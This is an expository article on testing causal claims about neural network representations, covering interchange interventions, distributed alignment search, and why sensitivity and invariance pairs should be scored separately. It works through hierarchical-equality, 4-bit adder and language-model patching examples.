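# Sensitivity and Invariance Tests for Causal Variables in Neural Networks

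## What does it mean to say that a network represents a causal variable?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, and often claim that some of them represent a variable. For example, a few neurons in a network that adds numbers might represent the carry. The sensitivity test and the invariance test check such claims experimentally. In both, a researcher copies part of the activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and compares the resulting output with what a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The sensitivity test uses pairs of inputs for which the variable has different values, and the invariance test uses pairs for which it has the same value.

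The result of either test means little without a clear definition of "represents." Researchers use the word for at least three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

### Decoding, influence and role

The weakest claim is that a researcher can decode the variable from a site, meaning the part of the activations under study, such as a neuron or a whole layer. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from the site's activations. For example, if a probe accurately predicts the carry in addition problems it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the carry.

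The rest of the network may make no use of that information. Take a network that adds three numbers x, y and z by way of three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad h_3 = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

A probe on $h_3$ recovers x + y without error. But the output multiplies $h_3$ by zero, so the network would still give the right sum if $h_3$ were set to a million. The probe can't distinguish $h_1$ from $h_3$ because it depends only on how the activations vary with the input, not on how they affect the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue that this problem applies to probing in general, because a probe measures correlation and can succeed on a representation that has no causal role.

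A stronger claim is that changing the site changes the output. This rules out $h_3$, but it does not establish which variable a site holds. Suppose z tends to rise with x + y in the probe's training data. The probe will then estimate x + y fairly well from $h_2$, and changing $h_2$ will change the output, even though $h_2$ holds z. Attribution methods, which score each component by how much it contributes to the output, have the same limitation. Geiger and colleagues point out that a single score for a site does not show which quantities the network combines there.

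The strongest claim is that the site plays the role that the variable plays in a stated algorithm, which yields a definite prediction. Suppose the algorithm first computes x + y and then adds z, so the output on (1, 2, 3) is 6. If we replace the value of x + y with its value on (4, 5, 6) and leave everything else alone, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the small network above, copying $h_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) does give 12. Copying $h_2$ gives 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, and copying $h_3$ leaves the output at 6. Sensitivity and invariance tests are about this kind of claim, so we need to state it exactly.

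### Causal models and the hierarchical equality task

A causal model is the hypothesised algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a list of variables, each with the values it can take, and a mechanism for each variable that determines its value from the values of the others. Some variables are inputs, some are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. For the two tests, a causal variable is an intermediate variable that the network is claimed to represent somewhere.

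The standard small example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects W, X, Y and Z. The answer is 1 if the two pairs have the same relation, meaning that W equals X and Y equals Z, or that neither pair matches. Otherwise the answer is 0. In a version close to that of Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, the objects are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the causal model is

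$$Z_{WX} = \mathbb{1}[W = X], \qquad Z_{YZ} = \mathbb{1}[Y = Z], \qquad \text{output} = \mathbb{1}[Z_{WX} = Z_{YZ}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. So (1, 1, 2, 2) gives 1, and so does (1, 2, 3, 4), while (1, 1, 1, 2) gives 0. The two equality variables $Z_{WX}$ and $Z_{YZ}$ are the causal variables. (The bare letter Z names the fourth object only in this task. In the general formulas that follow it stands for whichever causal variable is under test.)

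Psychologists have long used the task to study relational reasoning. It is useful for interpretability because the algorithm is obvious, but neither the weights of a trained network nor perfect accuracy shows whether the network follows it. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the model above with two alternatives. One has a variable only for whether the first pair is equal and leaves the rest to the final step. The other has a single variable that records the identity of the first object, and it makes all the comparisons in the final step. All three models give the right answer on every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. They differ only in what should happen when someone changes an intermediate value.

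### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, or swap, the researcher runs the network on a base input and replaces an internal value with the one computed from a source input.

Start with the causal model, and let the variable under test be $Z_{WX}$. Take (1, 1, 2, 3) as the base and (5, 6, 7, 7) as the source. On the base, $Z_{WX}$ is 1 and $Z_{YZ}$ is 0, so the output is 0. On the source, $Z_{WX}$ is 0 and $Z_{YZ}$ is 1, and the output is again 0. Now go back to the base, set $Z_{WX}$ to its source value of 0, keep $Z_{YZ}$ at its base value of 0, and recompute the output. The two variables now agree, so the output is 1. That result is the counterfactual label for this pair: the output that the causal model gives for the base input after the variable takes its source value. With b for the base, s for the source and $\mathcal{C}$ for the causal model,

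$$y^{*}(b, s) = \mathcal{C}\big(b;\ \mathrm{do}(Z \leftarrow Z(s))\big)$$

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the variable's value directly instead of computing it from its usual rule. In this example, the label is 1 even though the model ordinarily outputs 0 on both inputs, so a network could not match the label by giving its usual answer to either input.

The same operation on the network takes four steps.

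1. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the site, $h(s)$.
2. Run the network on the base as far as the layer that contains the site.
3. Overwrite the site with $h(s)$, and leave the other activations in that layer as the base produced them.
4. Compute the remaining layers from this altered state and read off the output.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{N}$ for the network,

$$\hat{y}(b, s) = \mathcal{N}\big(b;\ \mathrm{do}(h \leftarrow h(s))\big)$$

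If the site plays the role of Z, then $\hat{y}(b, s)$ should equal $y^{*}(b, s)$. A swap often puts the network in a state that no real input could produce, so swaps can expose differences that ordinary test inputs miss.

One pair proves little, so researchers count over many. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap agrees with the counterfactual label:

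$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(b,s) \sim y^{*}(b,s)\big]$$

Here D is the set of pairs and ∼ is a rule for what counts as agreement. The rule is usually that the highest-scoring class, for a classifier, or the highest-scoring next token, for a language model, equals the label. With a yes-or-no output, guessing would achieve an IIA of about 0.5.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand. Their network computes "p and q" for two inputs coded as 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

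$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. On all four possible inputs it is right. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for p and $h_2$ for q. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), and swap $h_1$. The causal model now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so the counterfactual label is "true". The network has $h_1$ = 0.45 and $h_2$ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, and it answers "false". The trouble is that each neuron carries a little of the other input, and the correct answer on (1, 1) depends on those extra bits being there. There are 16 ordered pairs for each of the two neurons, 32 swaps in all, and 6 of them come out wrong, for an IIA of 81.25%. The accuracy on ordinary inputs is 100%.

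Geiger and colleagues then used the counterfactual labels as training targets. A single weight update raised this network's IIA to 100% without changing its answers on the four inputs.

### Distributed alignment search

So far each site has been a neuron or a group of neurons. This is convenient, but we have no particular reason to expect networks to store one variable per neuron, and a search restricted to neurons can miss a variable that the network represents.

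The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows this with another "p and q" network. Its first layer takes the point (p, q) and rotates it by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers "true" when the two neurons add up to more than 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). To try to change p from 0 to 1 in the base input (0, 1), we replace $h_1$ with its value on the source input (1, 1). That value is 0.60, and $h_2$ keeps its base value of 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false", but the counterfactual label is "true". The network seems to have no separate representation of p.

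The network does represent p, but along a slanted line, and the earlier swap failed because the researcher had picked the wrong axes. The component of the hidden state in the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly p. If the researcher swaps only that component, the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28), which is the state that the input (1, 1) produces, and the network outputs "true".

A subspace is a set of such directions. To swap one, write the directions as the columns of a matrix Q, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and replace the base activations with

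$$h(b) + QQ^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

The component inside the subspace then comes from the source, and everything at right angles to it stays as it was on the base.

In a real network nobody knows the right directions beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. The researcher freezes both the network and the causal model, picks a layer and a number of dimensions, and starts from some rotation of the layer's activations. For each training pair, DAS swaps the chosen dimensions of the rotated activations, rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and measures how far the output is from the counterfactual label. Gradient descent then adjusts only the rotation to reduce that error.

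On hierarchical equality, in a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces of the first hidden layer for the two equality variables with an IIA of 1.00. In the same layer, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to a learned one reached 0.73. (These figures are for the training pairs and the best of three runs.) The causal model that records only the identity of the first object never exceeded 0.55 at any layer, so the swaps separated hypotheses that ordinary accuracy could not. In the third hidden layer, the IIA for the two equality variables was close to 0.5, presumably because the network had already merged them into its answer. The flexibility of DAS calls for some caution, since it could also raise IIA in untrained networks once they were wide enough.

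### Exact and approximate abstraction

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues set out the method in three stages: write down a causal model, search for sites in the network that might match its variables, and test the match with interchange interventions. They tested two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network built on BERT, a pretrained language model, had 88% accuracy and partly realised the structure of a logical causal model of the task, while a network with 46% accuracy showed no such structure. Later work added IIA and training on counterfactual labels, and then DAS. A 2025 theory paper by Geiger and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* extended the mathematics to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, which the earlier definitions could not cover. It also describes many other interpretability methods in the same terms, including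 activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering.

A causal model is an exact abstraction of a network, under a given matching of variables to sites, only if the two agree on every admissible intervention. An intervention on an intermediate site is admissible if it sets the site to activations that some actual input produces. Setting it to any other vector is not admissible, because the causal model has no value to pair with that vector. The abstraction also fails if two inputs produce the same activations at the site but different values of the variable.

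In a toy problem, one can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built a hierarchical equality network by hand, in which each of the four input objects is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. This gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for swapping one equality variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both variables at once. They used a program to confirm that the network and the causal model agree in every case.

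With 100 possible objects there are 10⁸ inputs and 10¹⁶ ordered pairs, and for a language model there is no complete list of inputs to test. Experiments therefore sample pairs, and high IIA supports the match on the pairs sampled. Chang and colleagues, for instance, score each equality variable on test sets of 1,000 pairs. Even if the network agreed with the label on all of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow disagreement on about 0.3% of pairs, which here is some 30 trillion. Stanford AI Lab writes in an introduction to the method that one matching swap is evidence that the variable is at the site, but only agreement on all inputs shows that it is.

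The 2025 theory paper calls such partial success approximate abstraction. To define a degree of approximation, a researcher must choose how to score the similarity of two outcomes, how to combine the scores, and which probability distribution over interventions to use. IIA scores a swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not, then averages the scores, but it does not specify the distribution. The same site in the same network can therefore get quite different IIA values depending on which pairs the researcher draws, and above all on how many of them change the variable and how many leave it unchanged.

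## What are the sensitivity test and the invariance test?

When the causal variable has different values on the base and the source, swapping it usually has to change the output in a particular way. When it has the same value on both, swapping it should have no effect. The sensitivity test therefore scores a site on the first kind of pair, and the invariance test scores it on the second.

### The two sets and the two scores

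Start with a collection D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. Run the causal model on both inputs and compare the values of Z. This splits D into two sets:

$$D_S = \{(b,s) \in D : Z(b) \neq Z(s)\}, \qquad D_I = \{(b,s) \in D : Z(b) = Z(s)\}$$

Each pair is either a sensitivity pair (in $D_S$) or an invariance pair (in $D_I$), never both. Which set a pair belongs to depends only on the causal model, so a researcher can sort the pairs before looking inside the network.

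The sensitivity score S and the invariance score I are the shares of pairs in each set on which the network's output after the swap, $\hat{y}$, equals the counterfactual label $y^{*}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{|D_S|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D_S} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(b,s) = y^{*}(b,s)\big], \qquad I = \frac{1}{|D_I|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D_I} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(b,s) = y^{*}(b,s)\big]$$

Both scores use the same formula, but on an invariance pair the label takes a very simple form. Z(s) equals Z(b), so the intervention sets Z to the value it already had:

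$$y^{*}(b,s) = \mathcal{C}\big(b;\ \mathrm{do}(Z \leftarrow Z(s))\big) = \mathcal{C}\big(b;\ \mathrm{do}(Z \leftarrow Z(b))\big) = \mathcal{C}(b)$$

In an invariance pair, the source has the same value of Z as the base but may differ in everything else. The correct answer is therefore always the ordinary output for the base input. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the base (1, 1, 2, 3) and the source (5, 5, 7, 7) have no number in common, and their answers are 0 and 1. But the first two objects match in both, so swapping $Z_{WX}$ should leave the answer at 0.

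This assumes that the network answers the base correctly. If it doesn't, even a swap that changes nothing counts as an error. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore discards every example on which the language model answers the base or the source incorrectly.

In a sensitivity pair, the swap changes the variable, whether or not it changes the output. The label therefore has to be worked out from the causal model, and it may be the same as the base output. For example, in the "p and q" task with the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 0), swapping p changes it from 0 to 1, but q is still 0, so the answer is "false" before and after.

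A high S is evidence that the site carries Z's effect, because the later layers respond to the source's activations as though Z had changed. A high I is evidence that the site carries *only* Z's effect, as far as the output can show. The activations at the site may still differ a great deal between the two inputs of an invariance pair, and they may hold other information about the source, but the site passes as long as none of that information changes the answer.

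### A worked example: the carry in a 4-bit adder

Addition is a good example because replacing the carry in one sum with the carry from another can produce an answer that matches neither sum. Mueller and colleagues use the sum 17 + 25. The ones column adds up to 12, so we write 2, carry 1, and get 42. In 30 + 47, which equals 77, the ones column adds up to 7 and the carry is 0. If we put that carry into the first sum, the tens column becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the result is 32.

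Chang and colleagues use a binary version that is small enough to check completely. The task is to add two numbers that have four bits each. The bits of the first number are $A_3$, $A_2$, $A_1$ and $A_0$, those of the second are $B_3$, $B_2$, $B_1$ and $B_0$, and they are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 in that order. The causal model is the usual column-by-column method, starting from the right:

$$S_0 = (A_0 + B_0) \bmod 2, \qquad C_1 = \lfloor (A_0 + B_0)/2 \rfloor$$

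and then, for i = 1, 2, 3,

$$S_i = (A_i + B_i + C_i) \bmod 2, \qquad C_{i+1} = \lfloor (A_i + B_i + C_i)/2 \rfloor$$

Each column's sum bit is 1 if the column's total is odd, and its carry is 1 if the total is 2 or 3. The output is the five bits $C_4S_3S_2S_1S_0$. The sum bits $S_0$ to $S_3$ are unrelated to the score S. The causal variable in this example is $C_1$, the carry out of the lowest bit.

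Chang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this task. It reads its input in steps and passes a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. It reads $A_0$ and $B_0$ first, then $A_1$ and $B_1$, and so on. The lowest bits can affect the later columns only through the state after the first step, so that state is the natural place to look for the carry $C_1$. But the network also outputs the sum bit $S_0$ based on the same state. To swap only the carry, a researcher has to find the part of the state that holds $C_1$ without $S_0$.

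One sensitivity pair has 1 + 1 as the base and 5 + 0 as the source. In the base, both lowest bits are 1, so $S_0$ is 0 and $C_1$ is 1. This carry makes $S_1$ equal to 1, and the output is 2. In the source, only one of the lowest bits is 1, so $C_1$ is 0. If we set $C_1$ to 0 in the base, $S_0$ stays at 0 because it depends only on $A_0$ and $B_0$. But $A_1$, $B_1$ and $C_1$ are now all 0, so $S_1$ becomes 0 and the output changes from 2 to 0.

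| Run of the causal model | $A_3A_2A_1A_0$ | $B_3B_2B_1B_0$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $C_4S_3S_2S_1S_0$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 + 1 | 0001 | 0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 00010 | 2 |
| Source, 5 + 0 | 0101 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00101 | 5 |
| Base with $C_1$ from the source | 0001 | 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00000 | **0** |

The counterfactual label is 0, which differs from both the base's output and the source's, so 5 + 0 is a better source than 0 + 0. With 0 + 0, the label would also be 0, but a network that output the source's answer would match it.

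In an example invariance pair, the base is 1 + 0 and the source is 0 + 0. The lowest bits and the outputs differ, but neither sum produces a carry.

| Run of the causal model | $A_3A_2A_1A_0$ | $B_3B_2B_1B_0$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $C_4S_3S_2S_1S_0$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 + 0 | 0001 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00001 | 1 |
| Source, 0 + 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00000 | 0 |
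| Base with $C_1$ from the source | 0001 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00001 | **1** |

The correct output is still 1, and a swap that brings the source's $S_0$ along with its carry will get this pair wrong.

The source could differ from the base much more than this. In 14 + 15, or 1110 + 1111, all eight input bits differ from those of the base 1 + 0. The carries $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ are all 1 instead of 0, and the output is 29. But the lowest bits are 0 and 1, so $C_1$ is still 0, and the correct output after the swap is still 1.

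In this adder there is a short formula for the label on any pair. A carry into the second column is worth 2, so, writing the outputs as ordinary numbers,

$$y^{*}(b,s) = \mathcal{C}(b) + 2\,\big(C_1(s) - C_1(b)\big)$$

The swap raises or lowers the correct answer by exactly 2 in a sensitivity pair and leaves it unchanged in an invariance pair. The formula also shows that the order of the two inputs matters. If 5 + 0 is the base and 1 + 1 is the source, the swap adds a carry, so the label is 7.

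$C_1$ is 1 only when both lowest bits are 1, which happens on 64 of the 256 possible inputs. Of the 65,536 ordered pairs, 24,576 are therefore sensitivity pairs for $C_1$ and 40,960 are invariance pairs. The split differs for each variable. For example, the base 1 + 1 and the source 5 + 0 form a sensitivity pair for $C_1$, but $C_2$ is 0 in both sums, so they form an invariance pair for $C_2$. If a researcher instead swaps the site proposed for $C_2$, the output should stay at 2.

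### Other meanings of the two words

In medicine, the sensitivity of a diagnostic test is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly flags. S similarly covers only cases where there is something to detect. However, a swap must produce the correct output, not just a different one. When the base is 1 + 1 and the carry comes from 5 + 0, an output of 1 or 5 is as wrong as an output of 2.

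Machine learning researchers also use "sensitivity" to mean how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Low sensitivity in that sense is usually good, because it means the network is robust. In the sensitivity test, a swap replaces the site's activations with those from another input, which may be very different, and the researcher hopes for a high S.

The closest relatives of the two terms come from neuroscience, and they are also the easiest to confuse with them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe four properties that neuroscientists look for when they claim that a brain response represents a feature: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about it. With s for the feature and r for the response, they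 measure this as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r), which is not the invariance score, is the amount by which knowing the response reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 1 when the response determines the feature exactly. A response is invariant to other features if it doesn't vary with them. A brain area that represents faces, for instance, should respond to a face in much the same way wherever it appears and however it is lit.

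Both of these properties concern the relation between the outside world and the response. Pohl and colleagues treat whether the rest of the brain uses the response as a separate property, functionality. In a swap test the researcher looks only at the output, so S and I both concern how the rest of the network uses a value. The two senses of sensitivity can therefore give opposite results. In the small network that adds x, y and z, the neuron $h_3$ holds x + y but the output multiplies it by zero. In the neuroscientists' sense $h_3$ is perfectly sensitive to x + y, but its sensitivity score for x + y is 0 because swapping it never changes the output when it should.

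*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) is closer to the swap tests. It has the same four criteria, and adds that one can check functionality with analogues of the other three, by testing how behaviour depends on the response instead of how the response depends on the feature. S and I are roughly analogues of this kind, but they use the output in place of behaviour and a causal model to determine what the output should be.

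### Why score the two sets separately?

Chang and colleagues keep one test set of sensitivity pairs and one of invariance pairs for each causal variable, and score each set separately. Hierarchical equality has two variables and therefore four test sets. For the adder, they sort 1,664 test pairs into sensitivity and invariance sets three times, once for each of the internal carries $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. To get a single score, they average over all the sets with equal weight, so the result doesn't depend on how many pairs of each kind they drew.

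They present this as a departure from earlier work, including the 2023 paper on DAS, a follow-up that scaled the method to a larger model, and *MIB*, all of which computed IIA on sets that mixed both kinds of pair. IIA on a mixed set is an average of S and I, weighted by the share of each kind of pair. Chang and colleagues object that the result is hard to interpret, since a method that has found nothing can still do well if most of the pairs are invariance pairs. For example, if the four objects in hierarchical equality were random whole numbers from 1 to 100, W and X would match on 1% of inputs, so only about 2% of pairs would change $Z_{WX}$. A swap that never altered the output would then have an IIA of about 98%. Scored separately, it would have an I of 1 and an S of 0.

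Earlier researchers took some precautions. In the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues balanced their data across the two output labels. This stops a network from scoring above 50% by always giving the same answer, but it does not control the share of pairs on which the variable changes. Mueller and colleagues warn that sampling sources naively can miss crucial cases, and they choose pairs on which different variables predict different outputs.

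Measurements in the follow-up to DAS, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), show this problem. Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price lies between two bounds. As a baseline, they swapped randomly chosen directions instead of learned ones. The baseline IIA was about 0.50 for causal models that check the price against one or both bounds, and about 0.60 for two rival causal models. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to how often the swap is supposed to flip the original answer. The better of the two rivals reached 0.72, which is 0.22 above an assumed baseline of 0.50 but only about 0.12 above the measured one. Reporting a baseline helps a reader interpret the average, but it doesn't show which kind of pair the site failed on.

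Researchers sometimes use only sensitivity pairs. In their largest experiment, where the language model Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions, Chang and colleagues themselves test each variable on 200 sensitivity pairs and no invariance pairs. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly uses only pairs whose counterfactual output differs from the model's original output, so that any effect of the swap would be visible in the model's behaviour. This excludes every invariance pair, because the correct output on an invariance pair is the original one.

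## Why is passing the sensitivity test alone not enough?

The two inputs in a sensitivity pair differ in the causal variable Z, but they usually also differ in other ways, such as in other variables, their final answers or surface features. A swap carries over everything the site holds, so a high S has several possible explanations besides the one being tested. The site may hold other variables along with Z. It may instead hold the final answer, or a different variable that happened to change with Z. The swap may also produce the expected answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

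### Copying the whole state

Suppose a researcher claims that the adder's state after the first step holds the carry $C_1$, and tests this with a whole-state swap, which replaces all 16 numbers. The state also holds the lowest sum bit $S_0$, so the swap replaces both variables.

At the end of the first step, the network has read only $A_0$ and $B_0$, so replacing its state with the source's has the same effect as giving it an input with the source's lowest bits and the base's other bits. Chang and colleagues trained their network until it was right on all 256 inputs, so after the swap it outputs the correct sum for this mixed input.

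| Kind of pair for $C_1$ | Base | Source | Counterfactual label | Output after the whole-state swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 | **0** |
| Sensitivity, $S_0$ also changes | 1 + 1 | 5 + 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Sensitivity, $S_0$ stays the same | 1 + 1 | 4 + 0 | 0 | **0** |

On the invariance pair, the swap replaces the base's $S_0$ with the source's, and the output falls from 1 to 0. With 1 + 1 as the base and 5 + 0 as the source, the swap correctly removes the carry but also changes $S_0$ from 0 to 1, so the output is 1 instead of 0.

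That second error is easy to miss. In binary, the output is 00001 and the label is 00000. They differ only in the last bit, which doesn't depend on the carry. A researcher interested in the carry might reasonably score only the four bits that depend on it, and the whole-state swap would then pass. (The same rule would hide the error on the invariance pair, where the label is 00001 and the output is 00000.)

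With 1 + 1 and 4 + 0, the swap passes even if every output bit must be correct. Both sums have an $S_0$ of 0, so only $C_1$ changes, and copying both variables in the state has the same effect as copying the carry alone. The output is 0, as it should be, and differs from the source's answer of 4, so this pair would give a researcher no reason to suspect that the swap copies more than the carry.

In general, the lowest column adds up to $S_0 + 2C_1$, and the label accounts only for the change in $C_1$. The error is therefore

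$$\hat{y}(b,s) - y^{*}(b,s) = S_0(s) - S_0(b)$$

and the whole-state swap is right exactly when the two inputs have the same $S_0$. This is true of 8,192 of the 24,576 sensitivity pairs, so over all of them S is about 0.33. But if a researcher happened to draw only from those 8,192, S would be 1. On the full set of invariance pairs, I is 0.6.

Search methods sometimes select whole states. In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the simplest version of their method chose all 16 dimensions of the state for each of the three internal carries, while DAS chose subspaces with 2, 8 and 4 dimensions.

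### Copying the answer or a different variable

In hierarchical equality, a site can pass the sensitivity test without holding Z. Here the variable under test is $Z_{WX}$, and the base is (1, 1, 2, 3), whose answer is 0. The table gives the output after a swap at three kinds of site. The last column covers both a site that holds the final answer and one that holds both equality variables, because swapping either one makes the network give the source's answer.

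| Source | What changes | Label | Site holds $Z_{WX}$ | Site holds $Z_{YZ}$ | Site holds the answer, or both variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7, 8) | only $Z_{WX}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| (5, 6, 7, 7) | both | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| (5, 5, 7, 7) | only $Z_{YZ}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The source (5, 6, 7, 8) changes only $Z_{WX}$. The source's own answer is 1, which is also the label, so a site that only stores the final answer passes the sensitivity test. Almost any network has such a site near its output, whatever algorithm it uses.

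When the source is (5, 6, 7, 7), both equality variables change. The answer depends only on whether they agree, so changing either one flips the answer. A site that holds $Z_{YZ}$ therefore passes a test meant for $Z_{WX}$. The invariance pair, which uses (5, 5, 7, 7) as the source, rules out all the false claims in the table.

A sensitivity set split evenly between the two kinds of source would give each false claim an S of 0.5, but random sampling doesn't produce an even split. If the objects are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, $Z_{YZ}$ stays the same on about 98% of pairs, so a site that holds only the answer has an S of about 0.98. Random invariance pairs also rarely change $Z_{YZ}$, which would make that test just as easy to pass, so the choice of pairs matters for both tests.

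The sensitivity test has a further weakness on tasks with yes-or-no answers. In hierarchical equality, the label for every sensitivity pair is the opposite of the base answer, so a swap that flipped the answer for any reason, including by disrupting the computation, would have a perfect S. The adder is less vulnerable because a disrupted network could output many different wrong sums.

### Activation patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt

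In language models, the most common form of swap is activation patching. A researcher writes a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that has the same form but a different correct answer. They copy the activations at a site from one run into the other and measure how far the output moves towards the source prompt's answer. If it moves a long way, they conclude that the site matters for the behaviour.

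Comparing two prompts that differ in the variable of interest is mainly a sensitivity test. Without that difference, there would be no effect to measure. The output is expected to change, and a larger change counts as a better result. The comparison includes no invariance pairs, so it doesn't check whether the output stays the same when it should.

The expected answer in the sensitivity test is also the source's own answer, so a site passes easily if it holds everything that determines the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying a layer's activations at every position always has the full effect of replacing the prompt. The later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the source, so they produce the source's output. The same holds for copying the last state before the output. Both swaps score 100% without showing which variables the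 site holds.

Copying the whole state does much worse when a benchmark also requires other things to stay the same. RAVEL, for example, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the language spoken in a city, without changing the others. A copy of the whole state changes all of them, and Mueller and colleagues, who include RAVEL in *MIB*, report that this baseline fails completely.

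Activation patching can still show how much of the difference between two prompts reaches the output through a given site, because it involves no training and any effect therefore comes from what the network itself computed there. Researchers can also use it to follow that difference through the network.

Tanyel and Ayvaz gave the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B a movie review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The negative version of the review replaces the adjective and the verb, which changes the expected next word from "great" to "terrible". At an early layer, copying the state at either word from one version to the other moves the output about half as far as replacing the whole prompt. By layer 10, copying the state at the verb moves it only 9% as far, and in the later layers the effect is at the last word of the prompt. So the information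 starts at the two words and moves to the position where the model produces its answer. We can't tell from this whether that information is sentiment, the identity of the words, or the choice between "great" and "terrible".

A small effect is harder to interpret. When a researcher patches only one of the two words, the network still uses the other from the base run, which limits how much the output can change. A site can hold the variable but still have a small effect because another site holds it too.

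Carefully chosen pairs reduce the number of possible explanations for success. The benchmark CausalGym includes subject-verb agreement tasks, but its pairs change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister". Success on these pairs could in principle reflect the noun's identity rather than its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and the learned swaps had about the same effects. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the noun's identity, but Tanyel and Ayvaz note that they can't separate grammatical number from a feature of the plural form.

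Researchers looking for circuits (the components and connections that carry a behaviour) also patch in the opposite direction. They replace everything *outside* the proposed circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt and check that the answer stays the same. Unlike in an invariance test, the variable differs between the two prompts, so a pass shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those prompts, but not which variable any part of the circuit holds.

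### Output and intermediate variables in a language model

An experiment on GPT-2 shows that a high score can mean little when the site is close to the output. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains language models so that a behaviour runs through a smaller circuit. Each round removes the connections that contribute least, then trains a small addition to the weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs. A round is accepted only if accuracy and general language ability stay within set limits.

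One of the behaviours is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had previously published an algorithm for how GPT-2 does this. It relies on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Subject-inhibition heads steer the later heads away from the repeated name, John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

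Senthil Kumar tested both steps with swaps in the condensed circuit, in a circuit found in the original model without training, and in the whole unmodified model. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, while the one found without training needs 61 for the same accuracy. Each test used 200 prompt pairs in each of three runs, and a swap succeeded if it flipped the answer as the algorithm predicts.

| What the swap replaces | Condensed circuit | Untrained circuit | Unmodified model |
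|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover outputs (output variable) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Subject-inhibition heads (intermediate variable) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random heads, in place of subject inhibition | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The three networks score almost the same on the output variable. We should expect this, because the name mover heads write the answer. Any network that writes its answer through these heads will give the source's name when we swap them, however it chose that name. A score of 0.995 therefore shows where the computation ends, but gives almost no evidence about the steps before that.

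The intermediate variable separates the three clearly, with no overlap between their ranges over the three runs. To pass this test, a swap has to change a quantity that other heads then use to choose a name. The unmodified model probably scores lowest because its other paths still carry the base's information, although this experiment can't confirm that.

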